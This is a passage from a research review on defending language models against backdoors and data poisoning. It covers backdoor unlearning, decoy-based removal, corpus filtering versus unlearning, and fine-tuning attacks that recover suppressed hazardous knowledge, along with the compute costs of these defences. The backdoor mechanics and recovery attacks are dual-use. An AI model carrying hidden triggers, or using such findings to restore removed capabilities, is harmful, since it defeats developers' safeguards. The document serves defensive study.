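The researchers tested the distance explanation with logistic regression and the direction explanation with linear regression. These simpler models have a single best solution, so the change needed to remove the poison is easy to compute. The results supported both explanations, but they don't establish that large language models work the same way.

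The second explanation fits the evidence from repairs, where training on text without the trigger often left backdoors in place. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a similar idea to define a condition for complete removal. The unlearning update must align with what the model learned from the backdoor and be orthogonal to its ordinary task. In the CLIP experiments, gradient ascent on triggered examples met the first half of this condition at first, but as it continued, it could drift in arbitrary directions largely unrelated to the backdoor.

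### When the defender knows only some of the poison

A defender will usually have found only part of the poisoned data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied how this affects unlearning. In most of their tests, they manipulated 1% of the training images, then gave each unlearning method a random share of those images, from 10% to 100%.

The experiments used two kinds of manipulation. One was a backdoor, in which a small patch in the corner of an image made the model assign the image to a fixed class. The other swapped labels between two classes, such as maples and oaks, so that the model confused them without any trigger.

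Exact unlearning failed against the backdoor unless the defender had found nearly all the poison. When the defender removed 400 of the 500 poisoned images (1 per cent of CIFAR-10) and retrained from scratch, the new model still learned the same backdoor from the other 100. Documents that a filter misses can have the same effect. Retraining is the standard for unlearning when someone asks a company to delete their data, because the request specifies what to delete. Goel and colleagues argue that it stops being the standard when the retained data may still contain poison.

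SSD was the exception. It removed the backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, which is 50 of the 500. It works in three steps:

1. For each parameter, estimate how sensitive the model's loss is to that parameter on the forget set, I(forget), and on the training data as a whole, I(all).
2. Select the parameters for which I(forget) is more than α times I(all).
3. Multiply each selected parameter by λ × I(all) / I(forget), or leave it alone if that number is greater than 1.

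The constants α and λ set how many parameters the method changes and by how much. SSD never trains on the retained data, so the undiscovered poison in it cannot reintroduce the backdoor. That poison is also too rare to have much effect on I(all), which is an average over the whole dataset.

SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It also did nothing about the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor relied heavily on a few parameters, with ratios of I(forget) to I(all) of up to about 800. For the swapped labels, no ratio reached 200. The confusion seemed to be spread over many parameters, none of which stood out enough for SSD to shrink it. A planted belief in a language model has no trigger either, so it may well be similarly spread out, but these experiments didn't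 test that.

SSD also failed in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, even when all the poisoned data had been identified. They attribute the difference to their attacks being harder to remove than a patch in the corner of an image.

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved SSD by making its importance estimates less prone to extreme values. They also added an automatic search for settings, which uses the model's accuracy on the known poison as a guide to the poison not yet found. They averaged the results over several amounts of poison and over defenders who had found anything from a single poisoned image to all of them. Their method removed 94% of the poison's effect, compared with 83% for SSD and 41% for retraining. It lowered accuracy by 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for SSD.

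Another approach is to find the rest of the poisoned data before unlearning. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) start from one image that the poisoned model gets wrong and use influence functions to estimate how much each training image contributed to that mistake. They then alter the misclassified image, for example by blurring or rotating it, give it a random label, and estimate again. The influence of poisoned training images falls consistently, while that of clean ones shows no clear pattern.

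Retraining without the flagged images gave some of the best results, partly because it worked well despite false alarms. SCRUB and SSD lost a lot of accuracy when many flagged images were clean. The method needs at least one known mistake to work from, which for a backdoor means somebody has already come across the trigger.

All the evidence on partly identified poison in these papers comes from image classifiers, and there is reason to doubt that it carries over to text. Goel and colleagues found that SCRUB, which had done poorly elsewhere, worked well on medical scans with only two possible labels. Pushing the model away from the wrong label left only the right one. A language model pushed away from a planted answer still has thousands of other tokens to choose from, most of them wrong. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) warns that unlearned language models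 may produce fluent but incorrect answers, or nonsense, because current methods redirect what the model knows instead of erasing it.

### Teaching a model to ignore a trigger

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can remove the backdoor without the original poisoned data, by training the model on new examples in which nothing unusual follows the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* to study how removing one backdoor affects a model's others.

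They worked with six base models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They aimed to give each model eight backdoors, in four pairs:

- switching to French, or to German
- describing something positive, or something negative
- writing the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB", or the same sentence with "ALICE"
- writing only in capitals, or only in lower case

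One targeted backdoor was suppressed by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text in which one passage in a hundred contained the trigger, followed by the passage's normal continuation. At 1,024 passages per step, the training used only about 200 triggered passages.

Several other backdoors weakened too. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that controlled capital letters also disabled the French one. A control run on the same kind of web text without triggers left all the backdoors intact, so the effect came from learning to ignore a trigger.

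When the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived, and the triggers for "BOB" and "ALICE" still worked almost every time. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor, however, weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism in the model. Microsoft's trigger scanner finds fixed responses most reliably, so the two defences might complement each other.

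To explain why some removals spread and others don't, the researchers compared what each one changed inside the model. For every attention head and every MLP (the other main type of component in each layer), they measured how far its activations moved during a removal, averaged over text containing a particular trigger. They call the difference between two removals the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD):

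CASD = Σ over components |shift during removal A − shift during removal B|.

Here B is the direct removal of the backdoor in question and A is the removal of a different one. Suppose a model has only two components, and removing the French backdoor directly moves them by 0.5 and 0.1. If removing the German one moves them by 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. If removing "BOB" moves them by 0 and 0.3, the distance is 0.7, and the French backdoor is more likely to survive. (These numbers are invented.)

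In the experiments, a backdoor usually kept working until the distance fell below a certain level, then failed abruptly. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success (1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together) averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Qwen and Llama models and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

CASD explains a result afterwards, but a defender can't use it to predict one, because computing it requires removing the backdoor directly, which requires the trigger. It also measures how far each component moved but not in which direction, so two quite different changes could look alike.

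The Gaperon models provide the most useful evidence, because their French and German backdoors date from their original pre-training. Removing either one also removed the other. In the larger model, removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both the French and German ones. So removing one backdoor can remove or weaken another that was planted long before, even if the two were planted at different stages of training.

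The main reason for caution is that the researchers planted only triggers made of three unusual words. The models may have learned to ignore strings like that, so a trigger with a different form might be unaffected. This can't be the whole explanation, since the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of the same form and survived. But it could explain much of the effect, and Bouger and colleagues say that the size of their results applies only to triggers of this kind.

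### Planting decoys and removing them

If removing one backdoor weakens others, a defender could plant a harmless one as a decoy and then remove it. Bouger and colleagues propose two ways to do this. A developer could plant decoys during pre-training and remove them in a later phase, in the hope of disabling any backdoors an attacker had added. Or someone who suspects that a finished model has a backdoor could add decoys to it and then train them away.

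Two other papers have tried the second version. *Backdoor Collapse* relies on the unknown backdoor joining a known one. It trains the model to give harmless replies to two decoy triggers, using a loss that pulls the final-layer activations for them together. The unknown trigger then tends to produce the decoys' reply, and the defender trains the model to answer normally when the decoy triggers appear. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the average attack success rate from more than 90% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning on clean examples left it at 41% in Mistral-7B and about 90% in the other two.

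In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) got worse results with the same method on their own backdoored models, where 13% to 27% of attacks still succeeded. Their alternative replaces the decoy trigger with a set of ordinary science questions, which they teach the model and then make it unlearn while it continues to train on other clean questions. They tried two ways of unlearning, gradient ascent and rotating the model's internal representation of the science questions until it pointed the opposite way.

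| Model | Version | Attack success | Perplexity on simple stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No defence | 93.6% | 5.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient ascent | 1.4% | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Rotation | 1.0% | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | No defence | 93.3% | 5.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 2.1% | 11.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotation | 0.8% | 7.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No defence | 98.5% | 5.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Gradient ascent | 2.3% | 9.2 |
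| Qwen-2.5-7B | Rotation | 0.7% | 6.1 |

Gradient ascent almost doubled perplexity in two of the models, damage one would expect from an objective with no upper limit. The rotation loss can't go below 0, so once it reaches 0, changing the model further can't improve it.

Forgetting science questions is a surprising way to remove a backdoor, and the experiments don't fully show that it works. Rachapudi and colleagues compared their method with seven other defences, but not with plain fine-tuning on the same clean questions, so some of the improvement might come from that training alone. The backdoors in both papers also came from fine-tuning or later changes to a model, so the Gaperon results remain the better evidence about pre-training.

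### When the original attack fails but the trigger still works

The attack success rate measures only how often a trigger causes the behaviour the attacker wanted. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) studied text classifiers in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. They point out that a trigger can stop causing that behaviour and start causing another.

A backdoored classifier might sort news into world, sport, business and science, but label any article containing a trigger "sport". Gradient ascent lowers the score for "sport" on triggered articles and raises the other three scores, each in proportion to the probability that label already has. This does not favour the correct label. The model may then label triggered articles "business", so the attack success rate will be close to zero although the trigger still controls the answer.

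Their own method, TICU, trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. It takes clean texts, makes a copy of each with the trigger inserted, and minimises

L = L(clean) + 1.0 × L(prediction) + 0.1 × L(representation) + 0.05 × L(drift).

The first term preserves accuracy on clean text. The second measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the two copies, and the third does the same for the model's internal representations. The last penalises large changes to the parameters from their starting values. The original attack came back most strongly when the researchers left out this last term. In one news classifier, the share of texts that the trigger flipped to the attacker's label rose from 9% to 41%.

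Chapagain and colleagues tested five models, including three with about 7 billion parameters, on three datasets with three kinds of trigger. They mainly measured the gap in accuracy on triggered text between the repaired model and one trained only on clean data. TICU had a smaller gap than the best alternative method in 30 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger.

One example shows why the choice of measure matters. A Llama-2 model that classified film reviews had been backdoored so that an unusual sentence structure made it label negative reviews as positive. The best competing method was negative preference optimisation (NPO), with the triggered answers used as the text to unlearn.

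| Repaired with | Negative reviews judged positive | Accuracy on triggered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 6% | 67% |
| TICU | 20% | 79% |
| Trained on clean data only | not given | 79% |

NPO did much better by the usual measure, but its model must have misjudged around 60% of the positive reviews, since about half the reviews in this test are positive and its accuracy was 67%. The trigger, which had pushed the model's judgements towards "positive", now pushed them towards "negative". TICU's model judged more negative reviews to be positive, but its overall accuracy was almost the same as that of a model trained without the poisoned data. Some mistakes are unavoidable because rewriting a review in an odd sentence structure makes it harder to judge. NPO's result varied widely between three runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

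TICU doesn't always work. In a Mistral news classifier with the same kind of trigger, accuracy on triggered text stayed 32 points below that of the clean model, and the best competing method did no better. TICU also needs a good estimate of the trigger, which the researchers got by clustering the training data and looking for what the suspicious examples had in common. They didn't measure how often this step failed, and someone who has only the model can't do it.

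Chapagain and colleagues have not applied TICU to models that generate free-form text. The idea should still work there, since a defender can compare a model's answers with and without a trigger, whatever their form.

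## What happens when filtering and unlearning are tested on the same task?

In direct comparisons, models trained on a filtered corpus have withstood later tampering better than models whose knowledge was suppressed after training. However, the best of these comparisons withheld hazardous or specialist knowledge (biology relevant to weapons in one study, medicine in another) and did not test toxicity or backdoors.

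The experiments are still relevant to the other threats, because they compare how easily a model learns something new with how easily it recovers something a developer suppressed. They are a poor guide to whether a filter can find toxic or poisoned text, because virology papers are full of technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere, while insults and planted product reviews often consist of ordinary words.

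### Training a model without dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. They released the paper in August 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in an annealing phase, the final stage of pre-training, which uses better and more specialised text.

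The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the corpus.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

The "strong" version skipped the classifier and removed everything that the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in annealing. The "weak" version did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in annealing, where it removed only 5%. The researchers preferred to remove too much. On a test collection that included web pages, the word search caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

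They measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The original test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model is never shown the options side by side and the program compares the probabilities the model gives them. Guessing scores about 25% on either version. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

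| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did little better than chance when each answer option was scored separately. On multiple choice, their margin above chance was about half the unfiltered model's. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain their low scores, because training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples raised the weakly filtered model's score by only two points, about as much as it raised the unfiltered model's.

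The weak filter's apparent gain in general ability may well be noise. Most of it comes from one test, LAMBADA, and the paper gives the unfiltered model's score on that test as 47% in one table and 52% in another. The strong filter may have lowered the MMLU score by a point or two.

### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to keep its usual activations on harmless text and to make its activations on harmful text orthogonal to the original ones. It is closely related to unlearning, but the comparison did not include unlearning methods such as RMU. A companion article, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, leaves a comparison with unlearning algorithms to future work.

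Before any tampering, the two defences performed about equally well. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple choice, and filtering gave lower scores when the options were separate.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the withheld subjects, including the papers behind the test questions, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still below that level at the end. O'Brien and colleagues say filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training methods.

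Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which taught the models nothing about biological threats, also undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. The undoing of circuit breaking by unrelated text is evidence that the method had left the knowledge in place. The main attack is weaker evidence of this because it could have taught the model the subject again.

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is not a large obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. When they fine-tuned the weakly filtered model on the highest-scoring documents that the filter had removed from the annealing text, it regained less knowledge than it did from the papers used in the main attack.

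### When the answer is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models were close to guessing without the abstract but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. Filtering therefore gives little protection when a model has a search tool and the information is easy to find.

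Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model closed this gap, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. The combination also did better than filtering alone against prompts containing 16 sample questions with answers and against direct interference with the model's activations, but it made at most a slight difference against fine-tuning attacks. No combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied, because fine-tuning can remove the circuit breaking that makes up for filtering's main weakness.

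The researchers also mixed deliberately false biology into the annealing text, hoping to replace the models' correct knowledge with errors. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and some test scores rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

In an online post, O'Brien (2026) says that the paper may have been too optimistic about filtering. In 2025 he had played down fine-tuning attacks because chatbots then offered little to an attacker who already had the relevant data or a search tool. He no longer thinks that argument holds, because agents now do so much of the work themselves. He also worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution.

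A newer approach adds suppression during pre-training instead of afterwards. *DETER* (2026) reports that, compared with both filtering alone and RMU, this more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning at every model size and did limited damage to other abilities. If that result holds up, the timing of suppression may matter as much as the choice between suppression and filtering.

### Removing words instead of documents

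Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried three kinds of filter. Document filtering deleted whole documents. Loss masking left medical words in the text but didn't train the model to predict them. Token removal replaced those words with a blank marker, so the model neither saw them nor learned to predict them.

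Token filtering has smaller side effects because it can remove a medical sentence from an article about farming and keep the rest, while a document filter has to delete the whole article. Document filtering was also much less effective at removing medical knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, it set the model back on medicine as much as a 30-fold cut in computing power would have, compared with a 7,000-fold cut for token filtering.

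Models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. They showed no noticeable loss on science and humanities questions, though their biology scores fell slightly. The correctness of their written answers to medical questions also fell, by a factor of ten according to one part of the paper and up to twenty according to another.

To compare filtering with unlearning, Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered model. They then fine-tuned every model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the original unfiltered model did. The table shows how much more text the filtered models needed than the RMU model, for the largest models.

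| Defence | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Loss masking | 3 times |
| Token removal | 13 times |

RMU appeared strongest before the attack because its model was by far the worst at predicting medical text, but it lost that advantage almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to overcome every defence. The amount needed fell most steeply for RMU, so filtering's lead grew with model size.

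Document filtering had only a 1.5-fold advantage in Rathi and Radford's experiments, compared with more than tenfold in O'Brien and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that restored each model's knowledge fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used the same rate for every model in their main attacks. The subjects, model sizes, measures and methods compared with filtering also differed. Filtering lasted longer in both studies, but how much longer evidently depends on the test.

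Token filtering also needs accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

### Why a missing subject is easier to refuse

A developer who removes medical knowledge from a model may still want it to recognise a medical question and decline to answer. Earlier work on toxicity suggested this might not work, because models trained on fewer examples of abuse were worse at recognising it.

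Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer other requests normally. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more of the other requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents generalised badly, refusing other requests almost as often as health questions.

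Rathi and Radford argue that their result doesn't contradict the work on toxicity. A model that has never learned medicine can detect a medical question because the words are unfamiliar. This doesn't work for insults, because nearly all their words also appear in the harmless sentences left in the training data. Recognising an insult therefore requires understanding how its words combine.

A further test supports this explanation. Simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations told medical text from other text nearly as well as those trained on the unfiltered model's, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it discuss one branch of medicine and refuse another.

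### Does unlearning delete knowledge or hide it?

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe three degrees of success in unlearning in their July survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. A model may stop giving the unwanted answer to ordinary prompts, its internal record of the knowledge may weaken, or it may behave exactly like a model that never saw the data. They conclude that no method they reviewed reliably achieves the third, and that most achieve only the first.

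Much of their case relies on tests by Łucki and colleagues. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge in a model treated with RMU. Łucki and colleagues also raised a model's score on the WMDP biology questions to 64.7% by intervening in its activations, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They found that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training.

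When a model recovers after training on the forgotten subject itself, the result is ambiguous, since it may simply have learned the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two possibilities. They collected facts that give no clue to one another, applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on some, and asked about the others. Suppose a model unlearns 100 such facts and then retrains on 80. If it can now answer questions about the other 20, it must have kept them all along, because the 80 couldn't have taught it the rest. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

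In Deeb and Roger's first results, no method came close to halving the models' accuracy on the held-out facts. They later found a mistake in one of their four datasets, a list of birthdays for invented people in which some names appeared twice with different dates. After they corrected it, retraining could not recover the birthdays, so unlearning seemed to have removed them. Their conclusion about the other three datasets did not change.

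The correction provides a counterexample and casts doubt on a common way of testing unlearning. The models had learned the birthdays in fine-tuning but the other facts in pre-training. Deeb and Roger warn that tests built on facts added late in training may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. With only one such dataset, they can't be sure that timing explains the difference. The birthdays were also random, and a model may store isolated random facts in a way that makes them easier to erase.

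Other apparent exceptions are less convincing. Shankar and colleagues describe work by Fan and colleagues, who trained unlearned models to withstand small changes to their parameters and matched a tamper-resistant method that needs many more resources. But by O'Brien and colleagues' count, Fan and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attack lasted only 15 steps. Another method in the survey has a mathematical guarantee against membership inference, but that check failed to reveal leftover poison in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also finds that reported success depends on how researchers define the target, what data they retain and which recovery tests they run.

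### Toxic style

The durability of filtering does not seem to extend to toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues' work on safer pre-training, one trained on raw text and the other on text treated for toxic and harmful content. They measured compliance with harmful requests, not abusive language, on a scale from 0 to 1. One attack put examples of compliance in the prompt, and another fine-tuned the whole model on 3,900 such examples.

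| Model | No attack | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Treated text | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Raw text, with circuit breaking | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Treated text, with circuit breaking | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The treated model behaved better than the untreated model when it was not under attack, but it was no harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and easier to corrupt with examples. Circuit breaking helped against the examples, though the results were erratic. Adding latent adversarial training raised the treated model's score for the attack with examples back to 0.70.

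O'Brien and colleagues call the second model "filtered", but its file name suggests that it is Maini and colleagues' complete version, with rewritten text, refusals and warning markers. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about filtering alone, but it does suggest that even a more elaborate treatment of the corpus gives little protection against deliberate retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. Answering a technical question requires precise facts, which come from a small share of the corpus. A few examples are enough to bring out rudeness or compliance, because these behaviours require hardly any facts. Li and colleagues found that some toxic training text can make later suppression work better, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies only to propensities.

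This distinction is plausible, but two small models are weak evidence for it. It also concerns only what survives an attack. The experiments on toxic output and misalignment showed that filtering changes propensities in models that nobody has tampered with, so a developer who controls how people use a model can still benefit from filtering.

### False claims

A planted claim is a piece of knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' sense, since it is specific and may come from relatively few documents. If a filter removed every document that made the claim, later fine-tuning would have nothing to uncover. But their filter removed a whole subject without having to check whether each document was true, and it also removed a good deal of innocent text that shared the subject's vocabulary. The same approach to a false claim about a kettle would remove all discussion of kettles, leaving the model with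 no information about them when the developer wanted it to have accurate information.

Filtering remains weak against information in the prompt. A model trained on a perfectly clean corpus may still find the kettle manufacturer's invented comparisons through a search tool and repeat them. Circuit breaking would be a poor remedy, because it would disrupt honest answers about kettles too.

Unlearning has particular difficulty removing claims. The probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Shankar and colleagues describe how this can move probability to paraphrases of the text the developer wanted to remove. A model might stop writing that a kettle is the most reliable on the market and start writing that it hardly ever breaks. It would then pass a test that searches only for the original wording.

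On the other hand, a planted claim needs less protection against deliberate recovery than dangerous biology does, because a person who wants a good kettle has no reason to fine-tune a false recommendation back into a model. Suppressing the claim may therefore be enough, even if a determined attacker could recover it, provided that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't restore it.

### Triggered behaviour

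With a backdoor, too, the person running the model usually wants the defence to last. The attacker who planted it can enter the trigger but normally can't fine-tune the victim's copy, so the main attack in *Deep Ignorance* exaggerates the advantage that filtering would have against backdoors. The test with Wikipedia text is more relevant, because a company may well fine-tune a repaired model on its own harmless documents. Anyone who develops a repair should fine-tune the repaired model on harmless text and then try the trigger again.

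Deeb and Roger's correction also applies to backdoor removal. Most experiments on removing backdoors from language models used backdoors that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning. If what a model learns late in training is easier to erase, those results may overstate how well the same methods would remove backdoors learned from a poisoned web corpus. Bouger and colleagues offer some reassurance, since they disabled backdoors in the Gaperon models that dated from pre-training, but disabling a backdoor doesn't prove that the model has lost it.

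Shankar and colleagues go further, claiming that backdoors resist unlearning more than any other kind of harmful association because they are built into the model's structure. They cite no experiment comparing the kinds, and Bouger and colleagues needed only about 200 triggered passages to suppress a backdoor whose trigger they knew. Finding the trigger is probably harder than removing the backdoor. The survey also describes a finding by Dang and colleagues that some unlearning methods teach a model to treat words from the forget set as triggers, so its answers get worse when those words appear in harmless questions.

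Imperfect filtering may work better against backdoors than against unwanted knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, small increases in labelling errors weakened the filter considerably, because the model could still learn from the medical text that got through. A filter that let through a few dozen poisoned documents would still have stopped the gibberish backdoor. But O'Brien and colleagues could build a list of terms from known examples of what they wanted to remove, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

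## How much computation does each defence take?

Screening a corpus with a small classifier, or training a finished model to ignore a known trigger, takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. Having a large language model judge every document can take more computation than the training. Searching for an unknown trigger falls in between, and the defender can't tell in advance when to stop.

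### Two estimates and a worked example

Researchers measure computation in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived two estimates that are still in common use. To read one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training also has to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work as reading. So

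reading ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens,

training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Both leave out the computation used to relate tokens to each other in the attention layers. This would add about 6% for a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers that reads 4,096 tokens at a time, according to the formula in *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model.

Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10²², operations. The table compares some defences with that figure. For the two-stage filters, we assume that a word search clears all but 8.4% of the text, as it did for the documents in *Deep Ignorance*. The word search itself takes almost no computation.

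| Defence | Operations | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the corpus with a 100-million-parameter classifier | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.26% |
| The same with 395 million parameters | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.0% |
| Judging the corpus with an 8-billion-parameter language model | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 21% |
| The same with 70 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10²² | 179% |
| Word search, then the 395-million-parameter classifier | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09% |
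| Word search, then the 70-billion-parameter judge | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 15% |
| A 20-step removal run on 84 million tokens | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.03% |
| Retraining from scratch | 2.0 × 10²² | 100% |

Scoring the corpus takes the same percentage of the training compute whatever the corpus's size, because training and scoring compute both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. That percentage is the classifier's parameter count divided by three times the model's, so a given classifier takes a smaller share when the model is larger. The removal run's share is the number of tokens it uses divided by the number used in the original training.

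The figures for language-model judges are minimums, since a judge also has to process its instructions and generate a verdict. Rathi and Radford ruled out labelling their whole corpus with a 9-billion-parameter model as "prohibitively expensive". Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so by these estimates the labelling would have taken about 1.7 times as much computation as training that model.

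### What published filters cost

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed accounts of how much computation a filter takes. The most computationally heavy version of their pipeline used a classifier in both phases of pre-training and took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training run. Most of those operations were used to prepare the classifier.

| Step | Operations | Share of the filter's cost |
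|---|---|---|
| Writing extra training examples with a language model | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Labelling documents with a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Training the classifier | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Running it on the documents that the word search flagged | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 29% |

Running the classifier took about twice as many operations as the reading formula predicts for the share of documents processed, probably because documents with several technical terms are longer than average.

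The training run also used more computation than the standard estimate, at 8.32 × parameters × tokens. To save memory, the researchers discarded intermediate results and recomputed them later, which amounts to reading the text an extra time. The same filter would use about 1.2% as much computation as training if training matched the standard estimate.

A developer doesn't have to repeat the first three steps in the table for a larger corpus, and can reuse the finished classifier. For the 13-billion-parameter model, doing these steps from scratch would add about 0.9% to the training computation, more than three times the computation needed to score the corpus with the small classifier.

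Counting operations can also understate how much computing time a filter needs. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors (GPUs), or 2,880 GPU-hours. An H100 has a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training reached 40% of that, a reasonable assumption, it took about 22,000 GPU-hours. Filtering would then have used 13% as many GPU-hours as training, although it needed less than 1% of the operations. Part of the filtering was a word search, which doesn't use the GPUs.

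A classifier designed for the task can save computation. Rathi and Radford built one from two small models with 122 million parameters in total, one of which processes text forwards and the other backwards. It identified medical tokens better than a general-purpose classifier with 395 million parameters (F1 of 0.83 against 0.79). With the smaller classifier, scoring the corpus in the worked example would take 0.31% of the training computation instead of 1.0%.

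### The cost of influence scores

Influence functions take much more computation than classifiers because they need a gradient for every piece of training text. Coalson and colleagues needed 145 hours on one H100 to score a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model. They cut this to 7.5 hours by using lower-precision arithmetic, processing examples in batches, and computing the scores with a 160-million-parameter model. The smaller model's scores worked nearly as well for training larger models.

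At the faster rate, scoring 260 billion tokens would take 1,950 H100-hours. That is about 14% of the 14,000 hours needed to train the 13-billion-parameter model, again assuming 40% efficiency. At the original rate, scoring would take more than two and a half times as many hours as training. A developer can reuse the scores for other models and needs to score only new text when the corpus grows.

Once the scores exist, fine-tuning with them takes little computation. Coalson and colleagues greatly reduced toxicity with about 400 million tokens of further training, which for Pythia-2.8B took 0.13% as much computation as pre-training.

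### Are model-based defences too expensive for large models?

Short repairs are an exception to the claim in Wang and colleagues' survey that model-based defences need "substantial computational resources" and are hard to apply to large language models. Early stopping saves computation, and pruning needs only a small amount of clean text.

The 20-step removal run would take less than five hours on one H100 at 40% efficiency. In practice, it would need several H100s, because training all the parameters of a 13-billion-parameter model takes more memory than a single H100 has. CROW trains on only about 100 examples, so it should take even less computation.

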